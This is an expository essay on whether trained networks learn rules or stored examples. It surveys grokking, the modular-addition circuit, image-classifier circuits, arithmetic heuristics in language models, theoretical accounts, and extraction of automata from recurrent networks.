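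The claim about inputs holds if the disturbance is large enough to turn the picture into a uniformly random one. For the toy hands, the chance that the result is still a hand is one in 4.5 × 10¹⁵. But this probability depends only on the size of the class, so it is the same for any network that computes the class function, however wasteful. We can also infer little from it about small disturbances. A classifier that tolerates three wrong pixels will accept a clean hand after any single pixel changes, and people generally want classifiers to tolerate some noise.

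Ruffini contrasts this with a network with random weights, where he finds an average change of zero. But he averages signed differences, so changes from 1 to 0 cancel changes from 0 to 1. A network whose output flipped half the time could also average zero.

He reasons that if disturbing a node had no effect, we could remove it and get a smaller network. This shows that every node in a minimal network matters for at least one input, but not that it matters for most inputs. The hand-built network for "if *x* then *y* else *z*" is a counterexample to the stronger claim. It needs both of its hidden units, because with only one, the output could only rise or only fall as *x* increases, while the correct output rises for some values of *y* and *z* and falls for others. But switching off either unit changes the answer in only two of the eight cases.

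Trained networks are usually not minimal. Researchers have been removing weights from them since the late 1980s, and Qiu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that often only a small fraction of the weights is necessary for a network's performance. The best methods for rounding the weights of large language models reduce them from 16 or 32 bits to 4 or fewer with little loss of performance. Rounding disturbs nearly every weight, so it would not work on a network whose output changed with each small disturbance. Some training methods encourage this robustness. Dropout, which Lan and colleagues included in their runs, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which favours networks that still work without some of their units.

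## Do trained feedforward networks and transformers contain rules, or stored examples and heuristics?

A small network can store all 12,769 answers to addition modulo 113, and the experiments with random labels show that networks do store data on this scale when it has no pattern. Addition does have a pattern, and researchers have a more complete description of how a trained network computes it than they have for almost any other task.

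In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of results for an operation such as division modulo 97, then tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes just before 6. On division modulo 97, a network trained on half the table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after about a million. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

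In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,830 sums modulo 113, which is 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right while still failing on the other 70%. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%.

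### Addition on a circle

The trained network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at $ka/113$ of a full turn, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which takes only multiplication and subtraction. With $w = 2\pi k/113$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

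and a similar identity gives the sine. The last step gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For the sum 100 + 50 with $k = 14$, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 leaves a remainder of 44 after division by 113. By the same calculation, 50 sits at 22/113. The angles add up to 66/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37, the right answer.

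But on this circle, 37 has the highest score by only a small margin. The answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
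| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

If all five count equally, no wrong answer to any sum gets more than 2.6. The real network weights them somewhat unequally.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. For 433 of its 512 neurons, they found formulas that use sines and cosines of a single frequency, and they replaced the neurons' values with the formulas' values. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so what the rule leaves out was mostly noise. The final layers read the sum along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues blocked those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly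 among the 113 answers (4.73).

The rule formed gradually, even though accuracy jumped suddenly. Two measurements showed this: how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the rule formed, and the network came to depend on it even for sums it had already memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers. So for thousands of passes the network contained both a partial table of answers and a rule.

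A penalty on large weights caused the change, because the rule needs smaller weights than the table does. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised on this task without that penalty or another form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues saw delayed generalisation on division without a penalty.

The delay itself is poor evidence of a rule. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the same delay in other methods, including linear regression, where nobody would say the model had discovered an algorithm. The evidence that the addition network contains a rule comes instead from the formulas and the interventions.

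Training doesn't always find a short rule when one exists. Power and colleagues also tried $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, a formula only slightly longer than the one for addition. No network generalised within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table; the networks just memorised their training examples. Very short programs can generate both tables, so Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't predict which one a network will learn as a rule.

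### The same sums by another procedure

The attention layer in Nanda and colleagues' transformer can multiply, which the angle formula requires. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar transformer on addition modulo 59 but held its attention constant, which made the model equivalent to a feedforward ReLU network. This network also put the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

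A clock face shows why averaging works. Pairs that add up to 6 on it, such as 2 and 4 or 7 and 11, have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line, so the midpoint determines the sum. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure *Pizza*, after the slices around the lines, and call adding angles *Clock*.

Averaging fails when the two points are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, but so do 2 and 8, which have a different sum. With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network's scores for them should be weak:

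$$\big|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/59)\big|\,\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/59\big)$$

The factor in front distinguishes Pizza from Clock. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy on the sums rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because two points that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

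They also trained networks with attention somewhere between constant and fully adjustable, and found a sharp switch from one procedure to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. All of the networks learned to compute modular addition, but they used different programs to do it.

The networks may instead have run different versions of one program. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, point out that in both procedures each neuron responds to a band of answers that lie close together on its circle. The numbers have a different order on each circle, so bands from several circles overlap only at the right answer. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder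 of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The bands correspond only approximately to remainders, because a prime such as 113 has no factors to divide it into exact groups.

Their theory also predicts how many circles a network needs. If a network with modulus $n$ uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

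$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough when $n = 113$, and 12 when $n$ is a million. In trained feedforward networks and transformers, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, for both prime and composite moduli.

The common description, in terms of bands, explains why all these networks need so few frequencies. Explaining why a Pizza network is less confident about nearly opposite pairs requires the more specific description, which includes the fact that it takes averages. So the number of different programs these networks have learned depends on how detailed the description is.

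Careful researchers have disagreed about the mechanism even in networks this small. McCracken and colleagues write that one team extended the Clock account to networks that combine permutations, and another team then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

### Detectors built from parts

Nobody can write down a formula for "car" to compare with a network, so the evidence from image classifiers has a different form. InceptionV1, a feedforward network from Google, sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues aimed to read algorithms from a network's weights. They looked for the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly, then followed the connections between neurons.

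Neurons in the early layers respond to edges, textures and changes of colour. Those in later layers respond to curves and corners, and those in still later layers to eyes, wheels or windows. The weights show how the network builds the complex detectors from the simple ones. One car-detecting neuron receives strong positive input from window detectors for the upper part of its view and from wheel detectors for the lower part. A dog-head detector takes its input from neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The same edge detectors contribute to the detectors for wheels, faces and buildings.

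This resembles a program with subroutines more than a collection of stored pictures. If the network compared each photograph with stored cars, we would not expect its internal parts to respond to wheels on a bicycle. But "windows above wheels" is a rule of thumb rather than a definition of a car, and Olah and colleagues traced only selected detectors, so the whole path from pixels to label remained untraced. Some neurons also looked much less orderly, including a famous one that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

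### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and the rule is harder to find in them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. They copied internal values from a model's run on one problem into its run on another to find the parts that determine the answer, then examined the neurons in those parts.

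About 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough to produce most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, a particular last digit, or two equal numbers, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

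For 58 + 67, one group of neurons might favour answers from 120 to 129, and another might favour answers that end in 5. Only 125 is in both sets, although no neuron has added the two numbers.

The bands in the modular-addition network work in much the same way, so a collection of partial rules can also be an algorithm. The important difference is how long the description has to be. In the addition network, five frequencies determine where every band lies, and the resulting formula covers every pair of inputs. If the heuristics in a language model follow no such scheme, a description has to list them one by one, and they may leave some problems uncovered.

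Later work suggests that some of the heuristics follow a scheme. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied models from the same families and found that they represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Changing a number's position on the helix changed the answers. A neuron that seems to respond to "even" or "ends in 5" could be responding to the number's position on one of those circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. The helix only approximates what the models do, so it doesn't show how many of the heuristics a compact rule can replace.

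In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two paths. One roughly estimated the sum, and the other looked up the last digit that 6 and 9 produce, 5, much as if from a table. Together these determine the answer, so for this sum the model uses a stored fact inside something like a rule. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers caution that the cases they highlight are a biased sample, shaped by the limitations of their tools. Tidy mechanisms are easier to trace than untidy ones, and so are more likely to be published.

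### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function, one of them well organised inside. The networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. One can draw any hidden unit's value at every pixel as a picture, so all of the intermediate steps are visible.

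Their well-organised networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing which variants to keep. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw one of these pictures, a skull. The outputs were almost identical, but the hidden units differed. In the evolved network, they showed symmetric shapes and recognisable parts of a face, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, they showed irregular patches, and changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any of its features.

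Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because separate parts of it do what one mechanism could do, such as producing the two halves of a symmetric face. They also call it *entangled* because parts that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same defects, and that these defects limit how well the models generalise and learn new things.

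The experiment shows that gradient descent can reproduce data exactly without finding a better-organised program that was available. It is weaker evidence about large models. Representing the symmetry of faces does not help a network that only has to draw one skull, whereas the addition network was trained on thousands of sums with a common structure, with a penalty on large weights. The evolved network also produced many other pictures before the skull, so the two skull networks differ in the order of learning as well as the training method.

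### Trained networks as sums of similarities

Two general accounts of deep learning do not use rules. Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) proposes one of them. A *kernel machine* stores its training examples and computes its output for a new input as a weighted sum of the input's similarities to them.

The derivation is short. During training, each example $x_i$ pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its own error. This push also changes the output for any other input $x$, by an amount proportional to

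$$\nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i)$$

This number is large if the weights that matter for $x_i$ also matter for $x$, so it works as a measure of similarity. Adding up all the pushes over the course of training gives

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\, K(x, x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network, $K$ is the similarity accumulated during training, and $a_i$ is an average of how much the error on example $i$ called for a change.

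In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights $a_i$ are fixed numbers. Here they depend on $x$, because the average gives more weight to the moments when $x$ and $x_i$ were similar. This makes the equation much less restrictive, since one can write almost any function as a weighted sum of similarities, even to a single example, if the weights can vary freely with $x$. Domingos's result is therefore informative because it specifies where $K$ and $a_i$ come from, rather than because such a sum exists.

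A model that can be written as this sum can also be a rule. Suppose we train the model $f(x) = wx$ from $w = 0$ on one example, with input 2 and output 6. It learns $w = 3$. The similarity between $x$ and the example is $2x$, and the example's weight is 1.5, so the sum is $1.5 \times 2x = 3x$. At $x = 1{,}000$ it gives 3,000. The model is therefore both a weighted similarity to one stored example and a rule that applies to every number.

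Modular addition works in a similar way. Let the similarity between two pairs be

$$\sum_k \cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-a'-b')/113\big)$$

over the five frequencies. To score an answer $c$, average the similarity of $(a,b)$ to the training pairs that add up to $c$, of which there are about 34. Since $a' + b'$ equals $c$ modulo 113 for each of them, the average is exactly the total in the table of scores for 100 + 50. This illustrates the point with a convenient similarity, not with Domingos's own $K$. The examples can vote for the right answer because the similarity measure already contains the addition.

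One version is the shorter program, needing only five frequencies and a formula, while the other needs the same formula plus 3,830 redundant stored sums. Domingos's derivation also assumes plain gradient descent in very small steps. A penalty on large weights adds a term that doesn't involve similarity to any example, and this penalty helped remove the memorised answers in Nanda and colleagues' network.

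### Interpolation between dense examples

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein gave the other account in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), which covers brains as well as artificial networks. They argue that a network with very many adjustable weights, trained on a dense sample of the world, can respond well to new cases by interpolating between the cases it has seen, without discovering the rules that produced the data. They expect such a network to fail outside the sampled range, where a rule would still hold.

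The addition network fits this description too, since its unseen pairs lie among the training pairs in a table that covers every possible input. But interpolation needs informative neighbours, and pairs that are close in the raw inputs aren't informative. For 100 + 50, the nearest training examples are the 67 or so pairs that share one of the two numbers, such as 100 + 51. Changing only one number always changes the sum, so none of these pairs has the correct answer, 37, and a method that interpolated between them would never be right.

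The network can interpolate only after it has put the numbers on circles, where nearby angles give similar scores. Most of the learning is finding those circles. A network that only interpolates can therefore still have learned a rule, provided it interpolates in a space it has built. For pictures, where changing a few pixels rarely changes the label, interpolation between raw inputs may explain more.

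Tasks that can be tested on inputs outside the training range distinguish the accounts better. Hasson and colleagues' view correctly predicts that a trained network will often fail on such inputs, but a network that carries out a rule inexactly will fail too. For example, the trained LSTM whose counter drifted did eventually fail, but only on strings much longer than any in its training data. Interpolation doesn't explain why it succeeded on shorter strings that were still outside that range.

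### Learning as a search for programs

Many interpretability researchers favour a third view, the *program-synthesis hypothesis*, that deep learning is in effect a search for simple programs that explain the data. Solomonoff's ideal learner would do this by trying all programs and preferring the short ones. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar programs by adjusting weights, though nobody has yet worked out why. The main examples given for the hypothesis are the addition network and InceptionV1's detectors.

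One indirect argument that networks learn functions built from simple steps is based on the number of inputs. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of $d$ variables to within an error $\epsilon$, any method whose parameters depend continuously on the function needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures smoothness. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, $r = 2$ and $d = 100$, that is $10^{50}$ parameters. Networks succeed on pictures with far more than 100 pixels, so the functions they learn must be special in some way. They may be built from simple steps, but symmetry or data that vary in only a few directions could also explain the networks' success.

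In this hypothesis, a program is a composition of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. This restriction is meant to exclude lookup tables, in which a single step takes the whole input, but small pieces can also make up a table. For example, with seven bits for each number, about 166,000 two-input AND gates (plus some NOT gates) can recognise every row of the table for addition modulo 113. The rule differs from the table in using fewer pieces, so the definition must also limit their number.

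It also needs a choice of variables. A neuron in the addition network takes input from 128 values, so the pieces are small only when the network is described in terms of angles, and finding that description took considerable work. Supporters of the hypothesis can therefore say that an untidy network may run a tidy program in variables nobody has found yet.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They then studied it with the methods of neuroscience. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for only one game. But each transistor performs a general operation that isn't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call these "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The methods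 found plenty of structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Since the chip does run programs, failing to find a program in a system doesn't prove that there is none.

That much is right, and it weakens the argument from untidy neurons. But we know that the chip runs a program because engineers designed it to, and whether a trained network runs one is still in question. If a tidy mechanism supports the hypothesis, and an untidy one means only that researchers have used the wrong variables, then no finding inside a network can count against the hypothesis.

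A recent dispute about neurons shows how serious this problem is. The hypothesis explains neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a natural result of a program organised at some other level. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that neurons were mostly the right level all along. He helped trace the InceptionV1 circuits and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He thinks he and others misread the mixed neurons in that network, and blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

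This result gives the program synthesis hypothesis little support, because its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

The finding is still important because an explanation of the mess led to a change that removed it. Cammarata's figures for language models are more tentative. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately), but notes that the figure depends on what counts as a single job.

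In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

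But even if we can interpret every neuron in a network, the network may have no short description. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing what the largest model does for a single token would take nearly three million words. There may be a shorter account of how the neurons work together, like the five frequencies that describe the 512 neurons of the addition network, but labelling neurons one at a time won't produce it.

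The hypothesis becomes testable if its supporters say in advance how long a program they expect, and for which tasks. They would then have to explain why training missed the short rule for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ and the exact counting program that an LSTM can run. Perhaps these programs are simple for people but not for networks. Showing this would require a measure of simplicity for networks that doesn't depend on seeing what they learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a more modest kind of theory, which predicts coarse statistics of training and which measurements could refute. They expect it to complement work on mechanisms, and it might supply the needed measure of simplicity.

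Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for a full account of a network. Google DeepMind's group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaving models and the concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models become more capable. These reasons are practical, so the change is only weak evidence about whether large networks contain compact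 programs. But nobody has yet explained a large model as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained a network that adds.

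## What programs have been recovered from trained recurrent and LSTM networks?

A recurrent network carries everything it retains about a sequence in its hidden state, so we can look for its program by watching how that state changes. If the state moves among a few distinct regions, the network behaves like a finite automaton that we can write down. C. Lee Giles and colleagues first did this in the early 1990s, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026).

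### Reading an automaton off the hidden states

*Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) describes the classic procedure for extracting an automaton from a trained network. One runs the network on a set of test strings and records the hidden state after every symbol. A clustering method then divides the recorded vectors into a finite number of groups, which become the automaton's states. The transitions are given by which group follows which on each symbol. Finally, an algorithm merges any states that behave identically on all further input.

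Suppose a network with two hidden units reports whether a bit string has an odd number of 1s. On the string 1010, its hidden states might be:

| Read so far | Hidden state | Group |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.04, 0.11) | A |
| 1 | (0.93, 0.88) | B |
| 10 | (0.95, 0.86) | B |
| 101 | (0.07, 0.09) | A |
| 1010 | (0.05, 0.12) | A |

The vectors fall into two clusters, and this one string happens to show all four transitions:

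| Group | Output | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (even) | 0 | stay in A | go to B |
| B (odd) | 1 | stay in B | go to A |

A finer clustering might have split B into "odd, after a 1" and "odd, after a 0". Both groups output 1 and give the same outputs after any further bits, so the last step would merge them back into B. The last step can't repair a coarser clustering. If A and B were in one group, that group would contain states with different outputs, and the automaton would make mistakes.

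Van Rossem and Saxe (2025, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*) trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on this task, using all strings of up to ten bits, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to a lookup table of about 2,000 entries. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the network became accurate on strings of all lengths tested, up to 10,000 bits. The final automaton still had many more than two states, but minimising it gave the two-state machine above.

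Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings have similar hidden states and require the same output, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other's hidden state towards it then reduces the error. Their theory predicts that two states merge only if the strings require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and if

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

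Here $N$ is the number of continuations, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ depends on the architecture. $G$, which is less than 1, measures how much one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden states. More data and smaller starting weights therefore help strings merge, and longer strings merge first. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment agreed on every continuation.

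The change from table to rule was sharp. With too little data or starting weights that were too large, the network fitted its training strings perfectly but did no better than guessing on strings of 100 bits. With enough data and small enough starting weights, it got them all right. The theory includes no penalty on large weights, whereas the networks that learned modular addition needed that or some other regularisation. Results were similar for randomly generated automata. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, however, van Rossem and Saxe found clear merging only in the attention patterns, not in the hidden states.

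### Attractors as classes

Some recurrent networks receive their whole input at the start and then update their state until it stops changing. The best-known example is the *Hopfield network*. Ruffini counts it as a model because the pattern it settles into, called an *attractor*, can represent a class.

A network of five units, each +1 or −1, can store the pattern $\xi = (+,-,+,-,+)$ if the connection between units $i$ and $j$ is set to $\xi_i \xi_j$. Each unit in turn adds up its weighted inputs from the others and takes the sign of the total, keeping its value if the total is zero. If the network starts with the second unit wrong, at $(+,+,+,-,+)$, that unit's total is −4, so it flips and restores the pattern. All 16 starting patterns with at least three units right end at $\xi$, and the other 16 end at its opposite, so the network classifies each starting pattern by which of the two it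 matches in more units.

But a network with an attractor may only be storing examples. This network has stored one, and its class consists of patterns that resemble that example unit by unit. If we shift the pattern one place to the right, wrapping around at the end, we get $(+,+,-,+,-)$, which matches $\xi$ in only one place, so the network settles into the opposite pattern. To recognise a hand in any position, such a network would need a separate attractor for each position or an earlier stage that removes differences in position.

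Attractors also help networks implement automata. A network that tracks parity over 10,000 bits has to correct small errors in its hidden state, or they could add up, as they do in an LSTM that counts. The errors die out if each region of hidden states pulls nearby states towards it. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that a network that robustly learns a language recognisable by a finite automaton must organise its hidden states to match that automaton.

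### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Clustering requires choosing the number of groups in advance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided this by adapting L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. L\* builds an automaton from queries about whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct.

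To find out whether a string is accepted, L\* runs the network on it. In the parity example, the network rejects the empty string and accepts 1, so the two strings must lead to different states. The string 11 gets the same answers as the empty string, both alone and with further bits appended, so L\* assigns them to the same state. Once every state has a transition for every symbol, L\* proposes an automaton.

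To check the proposed automaton, Weiss and colleagues compare it with a rough automaton made by dividing the network's hidden states into groups. They start with all hidden states in one group and explore both automata in parallel. When the automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its groups and continue.

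They tried the method on the seven *Tomita languages*, a standard set of simple rules for binary strings, such as "no three 0s in a row". It recovered the correct automaton for each from a trained GRU in under two seconds. They then trained GRUs and LSTMs on 54 random automata, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. For GRUs trained on ten-state automata with three symbols, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on more than 99% of test strings, even at 1,000 symbols. Some of these runs reached the 30-second limit, but the last automaton the method proposed was still accurate. An older method, which splits every hidden unit's range in half, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

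These networks were chosen for near-perfect accuracy on test strings, and the languages had small automata. No finite automaton recognizes the language of balanced parentheses, because it can only track nesting up to a fixed depth. On a GRU trained on this language, each counterexample led L\* to build an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight levels within the 400-second limit. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, an error that random sampling did not find. The network had made no mistakes on its training set of about 44,600 strings.

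An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the extraction method soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was nearly random, and the run then timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. The timeout alone can't show that, because L\* has no tolerance for noise, and a few isolated errors can force it to add many states. However, the misclassified strings show that the network had not learned the intended rule despite its perfect score, a problem that Weiss and colleagues found "annoyingly frequent".

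### Training after the last error

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton without searching for counterexamples. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and build a tree with one state for each prefix of those strings. They then merge two states if the network gives the same answer for both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

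Given 300 strings and a simple recurrent network with 100 hidden units, this method recovered the correct automaton for each of the first six Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it did so in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% agreement, while a version that clusters the hidden states into a fixed number of groups got 57%. Merrill and Tsilivis caution that an automaton extracted from an LSTM may only approximate what the LSTM does, and they suggest looking for an automaton with counters instead.

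All the networks reached 100% accuracy within a couple of passes through the training data. Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more passes, and for the first six languages the number of states left after merging tended to fall, despite some sudden rises. Correct extraction also required fewer strings when a network had been trained longer. The hidden states were becoming more compact while accuracy stayed the same, so the change could not have been detected from test scores.

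One explanation is that continued training makes the weights larger, which pushes each hidden unit towards one of its two extreme values. A network whose units take only extreme values is a finite automaton. Large weights are therefore associated with a simple program here, as in the hand-built LSTM that counts exactly, but not in modular addition.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction beyond small alphabets, to automata that can read an infinite range of inputs, such as vectors of decimal numbers. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's architecture and training to make the automaton easier to extract. These changes help produce accurate automata, but the results provide less evidence about what networks learn in ordinary training.

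### From hidden states to Python

An automaton with many states is a large table. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched for short formulas that reproduce such a table. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. It clusters the hidden states, tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searches for formulas that update these labels. It then writes the result as a Python program.

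For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, $a$ and $b$. With $c$ and $d$ as the next digits of the two numbers, it found

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is column addition: $a$ is the digit to write down and $b$ is the carry. Michaud and colleagues also used a proof tool to check that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones that were not tested. That proves the program correct, but not that the network matches it on every input.

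The simplification can matter a great deal. One network learned to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without simplification, MIPS produced a correct program full of arbitrary constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs describe the same network, whose hidden state mixed the five numbers together.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including parity, sums of recent numbers and some simple equations of motion. It failed on balanced parentheses, binary palindromes, the largest number so far, and addition in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy or distorted to label correctly, and a few wrong entries in the table were enough to make the search for a formula fail. Other networks, such as those trained to report the most frequent number so far, stored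 information in continuous quantities, so there were no separate clusters to label.

Every network in the benchmark had perfect test accuracy, because Michaud and colleagues discarded tasks that the networks couldn't learn. The 30 failures therefore mostly reflect the limits of the extraction method, and nobody has shown whether those networks contained short programs. The 32 successes show that training can find short programs when the task has one and the search favours small networks, but most trained networks don't have these advantages.

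### Does the automaton depend on the observer?

John Kolen argued in 1993 that an extracted automaton may reflect how the observer divides up the hidden states more than what the network does. A network with one hidden unit and the update

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2} x_t$$

shows the problem. Starting from 0, it stores the bits it has read as a binary fraction, with the latest bit first. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 in half, we get a two-state automaton that remembers the last bit. Quarters give four states that remember the last two bits, and eighths give eight states that remember three. Each automaton has consistent transitions, and nothing in the update favours one over the others.

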